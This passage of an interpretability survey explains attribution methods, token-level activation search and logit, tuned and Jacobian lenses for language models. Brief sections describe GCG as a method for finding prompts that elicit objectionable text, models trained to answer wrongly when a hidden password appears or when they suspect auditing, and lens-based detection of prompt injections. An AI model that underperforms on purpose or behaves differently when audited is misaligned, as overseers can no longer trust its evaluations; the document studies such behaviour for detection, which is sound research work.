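The simplest attribution score for a word is the dot product of its embedding e and the gradient g. This is the negative of the swap estimate for replacing the word with the zero vector. For "good", the score is 0.50, which happens to be exactly right. For "fine", where the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the score is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, but the real difference between "fine" and the zero vector is 0.54. The gradient gives accurate estimates only very close to "fine", and neither the zero vector nor any other word is that close.

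Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient along a straight line instead. The line starts from a baseline x', which stands for an absence of information, and ends at the real input x. The integrated gradient for coordinate i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. To score a word, researchers usually add up the values for all coordinates of its embedding.

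For "fine" with the zero vector as baseline, the points on the line are (0.6α, 0.6α). The slope is always 0.5 in the first coordinate and falls from 1 to −0.2 in the second, where it averages 0.4. The attribution is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.54, which matches the real difference in output between "fine" and the baseline. The attributions for all the words together always add up to F(x) − F(x'), a property called completeness. In practice, Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. They needed 100 to 1,000 points for a large translation system because its output curved more strongly.

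Integrated gradients also avoid the ambiguity in a model's inner stages, because two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however different their hidden states are. Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find both sensible and suspicious patterns in a model that predicts what type of answer a question needs. "How many" counted towards a numeric answer, but "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer. In an English-to-German translation, the attribution for "und" fell mostly on "and".

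The result depends on the baseline. If we start from a padding token at (0.4, 0.4) instead of the zero vector, the baseline score is 0.44 and "fine" gets only 0.10. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture, which is a valid input and looks empty to a person. For text, they recommend the zero vector because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, but they concede that this vector is not a valid input.

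### Sentences made of interpolated words

The path also matters when a text has several words. Suppose a model's output is the smaller of two signals, one from each of two words. Both signals are 0 in the baseline, and their strengths in the text are 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line that integrated gradients use, the weaker signal always determines the output, so its word gets all the credit. If we instead add the words one at a time, the output rises only at the second step, and whichever word is added second gets all the credit. Averaging over both orders gives each word 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues say it is somewhat subjective whether to prefer this result or the one from integrated gradients.

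They nevertheless argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and derives the method from different sets of axioms. Such axioms don't guarantee that the path runs through inputs the model can handle sensibly.

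The standard path changes every word at once. Halfway along it, "The film was good" is four vectors, each halfway to the baseline, and probably none of them is the embedding of a word. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) objects that such a sentence may have no clear meaning, or a very different one from the original. His method moves one word at a time between its embedding and that of a mask token (a placeholder that some language models learn during training) and leaves the other words unchanged.

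This removes more of the original method than it may seem to. By completeness, the total for a word is then

F(sentence) − F(sentence with that word masked)

so two runs of the model give the same number without any points in between. The interpolated points affect only how the total divides among the coordinates of that word's embedding, and adding up the coordinates removes this effect.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, kept the path but moved its points closer to real words, although the points are still not words themselves. From the current word, their algorithm picks a neighbouring word as the next point, then adjusts that word's coordinates so that each one moves only towards the baseline. On a path from "good" to the zero vector, for example, the second coordinate is 0 at both ends and has to stay there, so "bad" at (0.9,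 −0.3) becomes (0.9, 0).

Sanyal and Ren tested the attributions by removing the highest-scoring 20% of words and measuring how much the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger drop suggests that the method found words the model relied on. The table compares the straight path with one version of the bent path for film-review classifiers. The distance shown is the average distance from points on the path to the nearest word.

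| Model and dataset | Distance, straight | Distance, bent | Drop, straight | Drop, bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.344 | 0.227 | 0.248 | 0.307 |
| BERT, IMDb | 0.333 | 0.190 | 0.107 | 0.195 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.669 | 0.439 | 0.222 | 0.227 |
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 0.708 | 0.470 | 0.226 | 0.121 |

The bent path was always closer to real words than the straight one, and it improved the attributions for most combinations of model and dataset. If distance from real words were the main problem with integrated gradients, RoBERTa should have benefited most, because its straight path was the furthest from them. But bending RoBERTa's path hardly helped on one dataset and made the attributions clearly worse on the other. A second version of the bent path also did worse than the straight one there. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) changes the path again and also uses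 the mask token as its baseline.

### Deleting words

Deletion avoids points between words altogether. The importance of word i is

f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

where f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives its original answer y for the text x. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested what this measure misses. They removed the least important word from a text, recalculated the scores, and repeated this for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. The words that remained should have been the ones the model needed.

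For a passage on the inventor Nikola Tesla, the procedure reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The reduced questions averaged 2.27 words for passages and 2.30 for images. For SNLI, the procedure shortened only the hypothesis, to an average of 1.50 words. With the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street", the model still answered "contradiction" when the hypothesis was just "dancing".

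People could not do the same. Their score on questions about passages fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 76.4% to 27.7%, below the one in three expected from guessing. Their accuracy on contradiction pairs fell less, from 76.2% to 60.6%. When workers compared a reduced text with one that had random words removed, they preferred each about half the time.

Feng and colleagues attribute many of these cases to the model rather than to the deletion scores. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" had the lowest importance score, although the passage describes two teams and the question makes no sense without the name. The low score is faithful, because the model gave the same answer without the word, but it isn't evidence that the model had understood the question in some other way.

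In other cases, a word's importance depended on which other words were present. In a question about a company that won free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word until the procedure removed "QuickBooks", the least important one. "Advertisement" then became the least important. Scoring words one at a time and giving each a single shade of colour cannot show this dependence.

Feng and colleagues then trained the models further to be as uncertain as possible on reduced texts. Accuracy on complete texts hardly changed. Reduction now left an average of 4.97 words in the questions about passages but only 2.20 in the SNLI hypotheses, so the SNLI model remained confident about very short fragments.

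### What a missing word should look like

A transformer needs some input where the deleted word was. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways of removing words at random from SNLI pairs and film reviews, using ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa per dataset. One can cut the word out and close the gap, replace its embedding with zeros, put in the mask token, stop all other positions from attending to it, or average over replacements that another language model suggests.

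The researchers took a larger fall in accuracy as a sign that the altered text was more foreign to the classifier. Using the mask token and blocking attention reduced accuracy least. With BERT on film reviews, replacing words with zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token. So the zero vector, the usual baseline for integrated gradients, was a poor stand-in for "no word" in this test. Averaging over suggested words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. That result is harder to interpret, because a natural replacement can change what the review says and so lower accuracy even if the new text is ordinary.

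A deletion score can be correct even when the input is unnatural. Hase and colleagues point out that if a particular model's output falls when we remove a word, the removal caused the fall. They object instead that such scores can reflect accidents of training. Suppose two classifiers learned the sentiment of single words but never saw the mask token in training. Both give "dreadful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but one happens to give the mask token 0.50 and the other 0.90. Masking "dreadful" therefore gives it an importance of 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

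Hase and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on each text together with a copy that kept its label but only a random 5% to 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. These classifiers learned to guess the original label of a fragment, whereas Feng and colleagues had taught their models to be uncertain about fragments. The difference is limited because learning to guess labels can also teach uncertainty, since the error is lowest when the classifier's confidence in each label matches how often a fragment has that label.

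The table shows how well several methods then found important words in SNLI. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's confidence, in percentage points, when only the chosen words remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the chosen words are removed, so higher is better. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many versions of the text, each with some words removed. The two search methods try sets of words directly.

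| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, trained on fragments | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, trained on fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| Parallel local search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |

A sufficiency below zero means the model was more confident about the fragment than about the full text, as Feng and colleagues had found with "did". After the model was trained on fragments, random search no longer found such sets of words on average. Part of the good result with ordinary training therefore came from the model's odd behaviour on fragments, not from finding the words that mattered.

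Integrated gradients did much worse than trying random sets of words when each used about 1,000 runs. The comparison favours the search methods, because they optimise the same quantities used to judge them. Even so, a method with strong mathematical guarantees can be poor at predicting the effect of removing words. Training on fragments produces a different classifier, so it doesn't help explain a model already in use.

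### Replacing words with realistic ones

Another option is to give the model ordinary sentences that differ slightly from the original. The visual tools that Liu and colleagues built in 2018 replace nouns and verbs with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. NLIZE uses such replacements to check whether a prediction is stable. However, WordNet often suggests rare words or obscure senses. The tools can also translate a sentence into several other languages and back into English, which gives more natural paraphrases if the translations are good.

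It is often unclear whether an edit should change the correct answer. When Liu and colleagues deleted "partial" from a question about a passage, the model's answer changed, but the new answer was correct for the new question. In natural language inference, "A boy ate an apple" entails "A kid ate fruit", and this entailment should survive changing "apple" to "banana" but not to "sandwich". A person has to judge whether each edit changes the correct answer before counting a changed prediction as an error.

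In *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) generated the variants automatically. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a sentence into a region of a continuous space and points in that region back into sentences. Picking points near the original gives sentences with similar content and slightly different wording. They warn that with an ordinary autoencoder, a small move in that space could produce a completely different sentence.

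They then ran the model on all the variants. For each output word y_j, they fitted

P(y_j appears in the output) = σ(θ_j · φ)

where φ lists with ones and zeros which of the original input words are still in the variant, and σ is the sigmoid function. A large value in θ_j means that the output word tends to appear when a particular input word does. The method needs no access to the model's inner workings, so they could apply it to a commercial translation service and even to a human translator.

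To check their method, they treated a pronunciation dictionary of about 130,000 words as the black box and asked which letters produced which sounds. On 100 hand-labelled words, the method's error rate was only about ten percentage points higher than that of a specialised alignment program trained on the whole dictionary. But the variants in this test were real dictionary words with similar spelling, so it did not test the sentence generator. They also report that their explanations of a translation model closely resembled its attention weights, but this is weak support because attention weights are often misleading.

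A generator like this makes small changes possible by using the continuous space of a second network, an autoencoder. A short step in that space is a small change for the autoencoder, but the model under study may respond to it quite differently. Two words, such as "New" and "York", may also be present or absent together in every variant, in which case the regression can't determine which of them produced the output.

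### Attribution in large language models

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. The model learns to treat the mask token as "no information at this position", so the mask is a much better baseline than zeros. The paper notes that autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next token, have no trained baseline of this kind. They never learned to treat zero vectors or padding tokens as missing information.

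The paper also says the model was trained on the states along the path from the mask token to the real token, which seems too strong. Masked training replaces whole tokens, so it covers both ends of the path but not the points between them. Using a baseline the model was trained on gives F(x') a sensible value, which fixes the sum of all the attributions. How this sum is divided among the words still depends on the model's slopes at points it wasn't trained on.

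In their survey, Barez and colleagues judge attribution useful for debugging and for deciding what to examine more closely, but insufficient for learning how a model computed its answer. They report that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Some methods give nearly the same explanation even when the model's parameters change, and some give a different explanation when the input changes in ways that don't affect the model. These problems are not specific to text.

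### Whether points between words mean anything

Liu and colleagues argued that points between word vectors have no clear meaning. In the film-review example, the point halfway between "good" and "bad" is (0.95, −0.15), and the formula gives it a score of 0.30. But no training text contained this point, so training never compared that score with a correct one. The point does not necessarily mean "mediocre", because the embedding of that word may be somewhere else.

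Gradients at real tokens can still predict how a model responds to other real inputs. Feng and colleagues used the gradient to choose which words to remove, and it selected the same words as actually deleting each one in turn. Ebrahimi and colleagues used gradients to find character changes that fooled a classifier. But both results concern gradients at real tokens, so they provide little evidence about the middle of a long path.

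Training can also teach a model what to do at points that correspond to no token. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained one copy of their news classifier with the correct labels but added noise to the character embeddings, which moved them to such points. The success rate of their attack fell from 98.2% to 87.4%. Training on real character changes instead lowered it to 69.3%. The attack used real character changes too, which favours that kind of training, but training with noise still made the classifier more robust to text it could encounter.

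Training cannot supply a reader's judgement. The path from a black picture to a photograph runs through darker versions of the photograph, and a person can look at each one and say whether it still shows a dog. Nobody can read a review in which every word is at half strength, so if the classifier gives it a strange score, there is no human answer to compare it with.

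## Searching for the text that activates a unit most

Attribution methods explain a model's output for a single text. To find out what a unit responds to in general, researchers can search for the input that activates it most. In image models, they call this feature visualisation. Liu and colleagues gave it as their example of a method that does not readily carry over to language.

Let f(x) be the unit's activation for a picture x. Researchers start with random noise and repeatedly change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation:

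x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

This procedure, called gradient ascent, resembles a training step, except that it changes the input instead of the parameters. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows the resulting pictures for many layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The pictures for early layers of such networks often show simple patterns such as stripes.

### From pixels to tokens

Applied to word embeddings, gradient ascent produces a vector that probably belongs to no word. One could look up the nearest word instead, but that word may hardly activate the unit. Suppose "apple" has the embedding (1, 1), "fruit" has the embedding (3, 0), and the unit's activation is

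f(x) = 10 − (x_1 − 3)² − 10(x_2 − 1)²

Gradient ascent ends at (3, 1), where the activation is 10. The nearest word is "fruit", at a distance of 1, but its activation is 0. "Apple" is twice as far away and has an activation of 6.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, first tried this direct approach of optimising the vectors. The resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the nearest real word. They then optimised the choice of word instead. Each position in the text gets a list p of weights, one for every word in the vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average of all the embeddings. The weights can change smoothly, so a gradient exists. But if they come from an ordinary softmax, the search may settle on a blend of many words, which is unlike anything the model saw in training.

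Poerner and colleagues solved this problem with a formula called the Gumbel-softmax:

q = softmax((log p + g) / τ)

The model now receives the blend with weights q. For each word, g is a random number equal to −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The researchers gradually lower τ, which controls how evenly the weights are spread over the words.

If three words have p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the random numbers are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3, the weights q at τ = 1 are 0.43, 0.53 and 0.04. At τ = 0.1, they are 0.11, 0.89 and almost 0, so the input is close to the second word. Over many draws, each word has the largest weight as often as p specifies. The search therefore tries different words, and by the end the input at each position is close to a single word.

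The researchers tested their methods on Imaginet, a small network trained on 566,435 picture captions. One half predicts the next word of a caption, and the other predicts visual features of the picture. The researchers looked for five-word sequences that strongly activated each of 160 output units, and compared them with the best sequences in a corpus. In both halves of the model, the Gumbel-softmax sequences produced significantly higher activations than the corpus sequences. The other forms of gradient ascent produced lower activations than the corpus sequences.

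In the language half, one output unit gives the score for "race" as the next word. The corpus sequence that activated it most was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. Gradient ascent found "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", with an activation of 13.32, which showed that the unit also responds to motorcycle racing. In the visual half, the sequences found by gradient ascent rarely contained function words such as "a" or "under". The corpus sequences had made these words seem important, because real captions contain them whether or not the model uses them.

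These output units are easier to interpret than most because each one in the language half stands for a known word. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that an earlier attempt to use the Gumbel-softmax on BERT did not succeed.

### Optimised vectors in BERT

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) dropped the requirement that the optimised input be a word. They optimised the input at a single position for 924 of BERT's units, then checked whether any words lay near the result.

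The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5. The researchers also ran every word in the vocabulary through BERT, and the word that activated each unit most produced only 1.3 on average, about 3% as much. The optimised vectors were only slightly longer than those of words, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The average cosine between an optimised vector and its nearest word was 0.12, which is lower than the cosine between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15) and much lower than that between "sofa" and "couch" (0.67). For 99.7% of the units, the word nearest the optimised vector was not the one that activated the unit most, as with "fruit" and "apple" above.

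Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single units do not encode words, and that explaining a unit by its most activating word is unfaithful because the word produces so little of the possible activation. The second conclusion seems too strong. BERT never receives the researchers' vectors in ordinary use, so an activation of 42.5 may be irrelevant to the unit's role in processing text. A unit could distinguish words reliably with activations between 0 and 1.3. The researchers concede that their vectors may be adversarial inputs, which exploit odd behaviour in parts of the space far from any word.

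They had more success with groups of units. For each of 100 words, they selected the 250 units that the word activated most strongly relative to each unit's maximum activation for any word, and optimised an input for the whole group. The original word was the nearest word to the result in 67% of cases. For "hilltop", the next nearest words were "rooftop" and "horizon". With groups of 10 units, they never recovered the original word. The test is partly circular because they used each word to choose its group, but it shows that gradient ascent can recover a word when enough units constrain the search.

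### Evolutionary search over tokens

Thompson and colleagues avoided points between words by searching only among real tokens. They built on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which others had developed to find prompts that make a model produce objectionable text. GCG uses the HotFlip estimate to shortlist token swaps, runs the model on a random selection of them, and keeps the best.

The highest activations usually come from gibberish, so Thompson and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural text. For a text t of n tokens, they maximise

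L = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ_i −log P(t_i | earlier tokens)

A language model gives each token a probability P based on the tokens before it. Cross-entropy is the average of −log P, so it is low for predictable text. In the Pile, a large text collection, 12-token passages have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 40 per token. The researchers count text with a cross-entropy below 6, or about 1 in 400 per token, as reasonably natural.

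The best text depends on λ. Suppose one text has an activation of 5 and a cross-entropy of 4, and another has 8 for both. At λ = 0.5 the scores are 3 and 4, so the second text wins. At λ = 1 they are 1 and 0, and the first wins. Since no single value of λ suits every unit, their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), uses eight values at once:

1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens.
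2. For each text, use the gradient to shortlist 512 replacement tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each text, each with one token replaced from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies and keep the best one for each value of λ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 300 times in all. Every 30 rounds, discard all the texts except one and continue from there.

A complete search for one unit took about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor. The table shows three of the texts that EPO produced for a unit in layer 12 of Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters.

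| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "KESTON has not escaped entirely un" | 4.61 | 4.0 |
| "TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un" | 6.00 | 6.5 |
| "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un" | 6.78 | 9.6 |

All three contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un", but it isn't obvious what the unit represents. Another unit, in layer 10, was easier to interpret. It responded to "for example" and "i.e.", and even more strongly to the unusual combination "i.e. for example". It also responded to the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". EPO found text that gave it activations 1 to 1.5 higher than those from the best passages in 500 million tokens of the Pile, at a similar cross-entropy of 4.

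But the search often got stuck. In 60 runs for the same unit, each starting from a different random text, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A researcher who ran EPO once might have missed the unit's main pattern. EPO's advantage over a corpus depended on allowing unnatural text. When Thompson and colleagues searched for texts that matched random directions in the residual stream, EPO did best without a fluency limit. With cross-entropy held below 6, the best passages from 100 million tokens of the Pile did slightly better than EPO.

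### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the activation and fluency of the text they produce. It includes 205 sparse autoencoder features from the language models Gemma 2 and Llama. Some features respond to a single word and others to a whole topic or style. For each method, the researchers considered only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 and took the one with the highest activation.

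They also modified EPO, because replacing one token at a time makes some improvements hard to reach. If a word has two tokens, changing either one alone may produce nonsense even when changing both would help. In one version, GPT-4o rewrites the candidate texts every 50 rounds. In the other, called EPO-Inpainting, a diffusion language model rewrites them every 15 rounds. It keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and a few random ones, and fills in the rest.

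EPO beat the top corpus passage on 95.1% of the features, and EPO-Inpainting did so on 96.9%. GPT-4o alone, given the top passages and a written description of the feature, did so on only 17.3%. EPO-Inpainting beat ordinary EPO on 60% of the features. These results are weaker evidence of fluency, because a cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 8,000 per token, far above the limit of 6 that Thompson and colleagues used with a different model. In a small test, human ratings of fluency agreed closely with cross-entropy, but this doesn't show that text at the upper end of the range is readable.

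Higher scores didn't always mean that a method had done what the researchers intended. A second task was to rewrite one sentence in a story so that the model would predict a different word later. One story ended with economists finding a healthcare plan "rash" or "sound", and the aim was to make "rash" more likely. EPO inserted "shingles" and "fever headache", which prompted the medical sense of "rash".

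The third task was to find a hidden password. The researchers had trained models to answer science questions wrongly whenever the password appeared. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a password of two or three tokens. If the password is "blooming flower" and neither word has any effect alone, no single swap brings the search closer to it.

A more informative search target helped in a related task. Some models gave wrong answers when a text suggested that someone was auditing them. EPO did not find such texts when the researchers maximised the probability of wrong answers. They then trained a linear probe on examples of the trigger and searched for text that maximised the probe's output. The resulting texts produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time, but researchers must know in advance what kind of trigger to look for.

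### Noisy gradients and fluent text

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, examined how well the gradient predicts which token swaps will raise a feature's activation. They took swaps that had raised it and looked up where the gradient had ranked them. Within the shortlist, these swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranks, although the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. The gradient underestimated many useful swaps, including swaps to punctuation and formatting tokens. It therefore helps to find a few very good swaps but is a poor guide to the rest.

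Their own method, ADAPT, relies less on the gradient. It first builds several sets of texts from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, adding or inserting one token at a time and keeping the most activating texts. It then alternates between swapping tokens based on the gradient and swapping them based on the model's predictions. It keeps the sets separate to avoid converging on one text too soon. On 486 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT found higher activations than GCG for 70.4% of features and than EPO for 78.6%. The researchers acknowledge that EPO was at a disadvantage because it divides its search among several levels of fluency.

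They also questioned whether fluency is worth pursuing. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations it reached. Three raters judged on a five-point scale how clearly texts for 60 features showed each feature's pattern, and the penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. For GCG without the penalty, ratings rose with activation, with a correlation of 0.645. ADAPT's texts received the highest ratings.

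But one rater was an author, and all three saw an explanation of the feature and its top corpus passages before rating the texts. The test measured whether people could recognise a known pattern in a strange text, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. Strange texts may also put the model in an unusual state. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports that optimised prompts consist largely of rare tokens. It also reports that probes could distinguish these prompts from natural ones using the model's hidden states, even though both kinds of prompt led to similar outputs.

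Search can nevertheless find text that activates a particular combination of features, even if no passage in a corpus does. Cardoso and colleagues looked for text that activates two features at once, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets. The result included the phrase "Stark magnet", in which Stark is the surname of a Marvel character.

### Lists of the most activating passages

The more common practice is to run a model on a large corpus and list the passages that activate a unit most. *DLM-Scope* (2026) gives a language model such a list, sorted from strongest to weakest activation, with the activating words marked, and asks for a one-sentence summary. One pass through the corpus can produce lists for thousands of units, but ADAPT takes about 80 seconds per feature. It would need about 15 days on one processor to cover the roughly 16,000 features of one autoencoder it was tested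 on.

The texts that activate a unit most may not represent the rest of its behaviour. In the Pythia unit that responds to "for example", activations above 5 almost always came from phrases of that kind, but many unrelated texts produced activations up to 5. Suppose such a unit has an activation of 9 on 20 passages about examples and 3 on 980 passages about other things. The top 20 passages look consistent, but they account for only 6% of the total activation (180 of 3,120).

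The corpus also determines which patterns can appear. Baeumel and colleagues describe work by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who looked for concepts in BERT's units using texts from several datasets. A unit seemed to represent a clear concept within one dataset, but the same unit seemed to represent something unrelated in another. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have missed the inconsistency.

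A list of top passages can also make a feature look narrower than it is. For one feature in ContextBench, the top passages were mostly about recent celebrities, but EPO found stronger activations with famous people from the past. The published description of another feature was misleading, because the feature responded mostly to the number "1". GPT-4o followed the description and failed to activate the feature strongly.

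Researchers can reduce these problems without generating strange text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups documents by how strongly they activate a feature, including some that do not activate it at all. A language model then predicts the documents' activation levels using only the feature's description. If the description fits only the top passages, the predictions for the middle groups should be poor. This would catch the unit with 980 unrelated passages, but it would miss a trigger such as "exmaple" if none of the documents contained it.

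### Optimised pictures and sounds

Continuous inputs make gradient ascent possible, but the result isn't always readable. Baeumel and colleagues note that feature visualisation without constraints also produces adversarial examples in image models. *Learned Features* lists several constraints that researchers use to get meaningful pictures. Researchers can shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly before each step, penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels, or use a second network that has learned what natural images look like. The fluency penalty in EPO and the diffusion model in EPO-Inpainting serve a similar purpose.

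Gradient ascent can also be used on speech recognition networks, but its results can be hard to interpret. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, describe a study of a network that turns spectrograms, pictures of the frequencies in a recording, into letters. The researchers generated spectrograms that maximised the network's response to each letter, and also averaged the slices of real recordings that the network had labelled with that letter. Alishahi and colleagues report somewhat interpretable patterns only for the averages, and note that even experts can find spectrograms hard to read.

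## Reading hidden states as words from the vocabulary

Searching for activating text finds inputs for a given unit. To follow what a model computes on a particular text, researchers have to start from its hidden states, hardly any of which match the vector of a token. But every language model contains a matrix that it uses to turn its last hidden state into a choice of token. Several methods, called lenses, apply this matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers.

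### The logit lens

A transformer ends by multiplying its last hidden state by an output matrix W_U, which has one row for each token. The logit lens does the same with the state h of an earlier layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model always applies before this step. The method is named after the logits, the scores that go into the softmax.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens with the output rows cat (2, 0), dog (1, 1) and car (0, 1), and a hidden state of (1, 2). Leaving out the rescaling, the scores are the dot products of the state with each row:

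cat: 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2

dog: 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3

car: 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2

The softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, so the lens translates this state as "dog".

The method comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The post applied it to a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and 1,600 units per hidden state. In the first layers, the top token was often nonsense or a rough guess with the right part of speech. The guesses improved in later layers and were often close to the model's final answer well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the method first gave "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive".

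The design of a transformer doesn't guarantee that this will work. As the post points out, a model could use the freedom to replace h with Ah differently at every layer, and the output matrix would then produce gibberish before the last layer. The post suggests that two things make such changes less likely. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, which tends to preserve the coordinates, and training usually penalises large parameters, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

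To nostalgebraist's surprise, the hidden states stopped resembling the input token almost immediately, even when a later prediction depended on that token. In a text that repeats the words "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the lens's top token only in the very last layers. The model must have kept the word in some form that the output matrix doesn't translate.

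The lens works less well on other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report that for BLOOM and the small model OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. They also found that the lens systematically favours certain tokens. They averaged its probabilities over many texts and did the same for the model's final output. The two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

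### The tuned lens

Applying the output matrix early means assuming that the remaining layers add nothing. Suppose that in the example they add (1, −1) on average. The state (1, 2) then typically becomes (2, 1), which gives scores of 4, 3 and 1 and probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The model will usually predict "cat", although the logit lens gives "dog".

Belrose and colleagues correct for this with a learned adjustment for each layer:

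TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

The vector b can make up for what later layers add on average, which is (1, −1) in the example. The matrix A converts this layer's coordinates into the last layer's. The researchers freeze the language model and train A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. The training needs no human labels, and a full set of lenses takes less than an hour to train on a machine with eight graphics processors.

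On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether it relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions in the hidden state that mattered most to the lens, then erased each one in the running model by replacing the hidden state's component along it with the average. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that mattered to the lens but not to the model.

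They then used the lens to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to make a model misbehave. One detector looked for unusual sequences of guesses across the layers and was almost perfect on five of nine tasks. A simpler detector measured how unusual the hidden states in the middle layer were. It did equally well on those five tasks, so translating the hidden states into words was not essential.

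### The Jacobian lens

Training a lens to predict the final output is a questionable way to find a model's intermediate steps. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. But this training rewards the lens for giving "8" as soon as the hidden state allows a guess, even if the state mainly represents "spider".

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question that required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards (the paper numbers the layers from 0 to 100, regardless of how many the model has). The paper's own method, the Jacobian lens, gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

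The Jacobian lens replaces all the later layers with one matrix for each layer l:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

The derivative is a table of the rates at which each unit of the final hidden state at position t' changes when each unit at layer l and position t changes slightly. The average covers all positions t, all positions t' from t onwards, and 1,000 short texts. If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

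The lens ranks "spider" above "8" because it averages over contexts. Suppose we push the hidden state a little in the direction that represents spiders, in ten different contexts. In four of them, the animal's name comes next, and the push raises the score of "spider" by 3. In one, the text is a question about legs, and the push raises the score of "8" by 5. Averaged over all ten contexts, the increase is 1.2 for "spider" and 0.5 for "8", so the lens ranks "spider" higher even when the current text is about legs.

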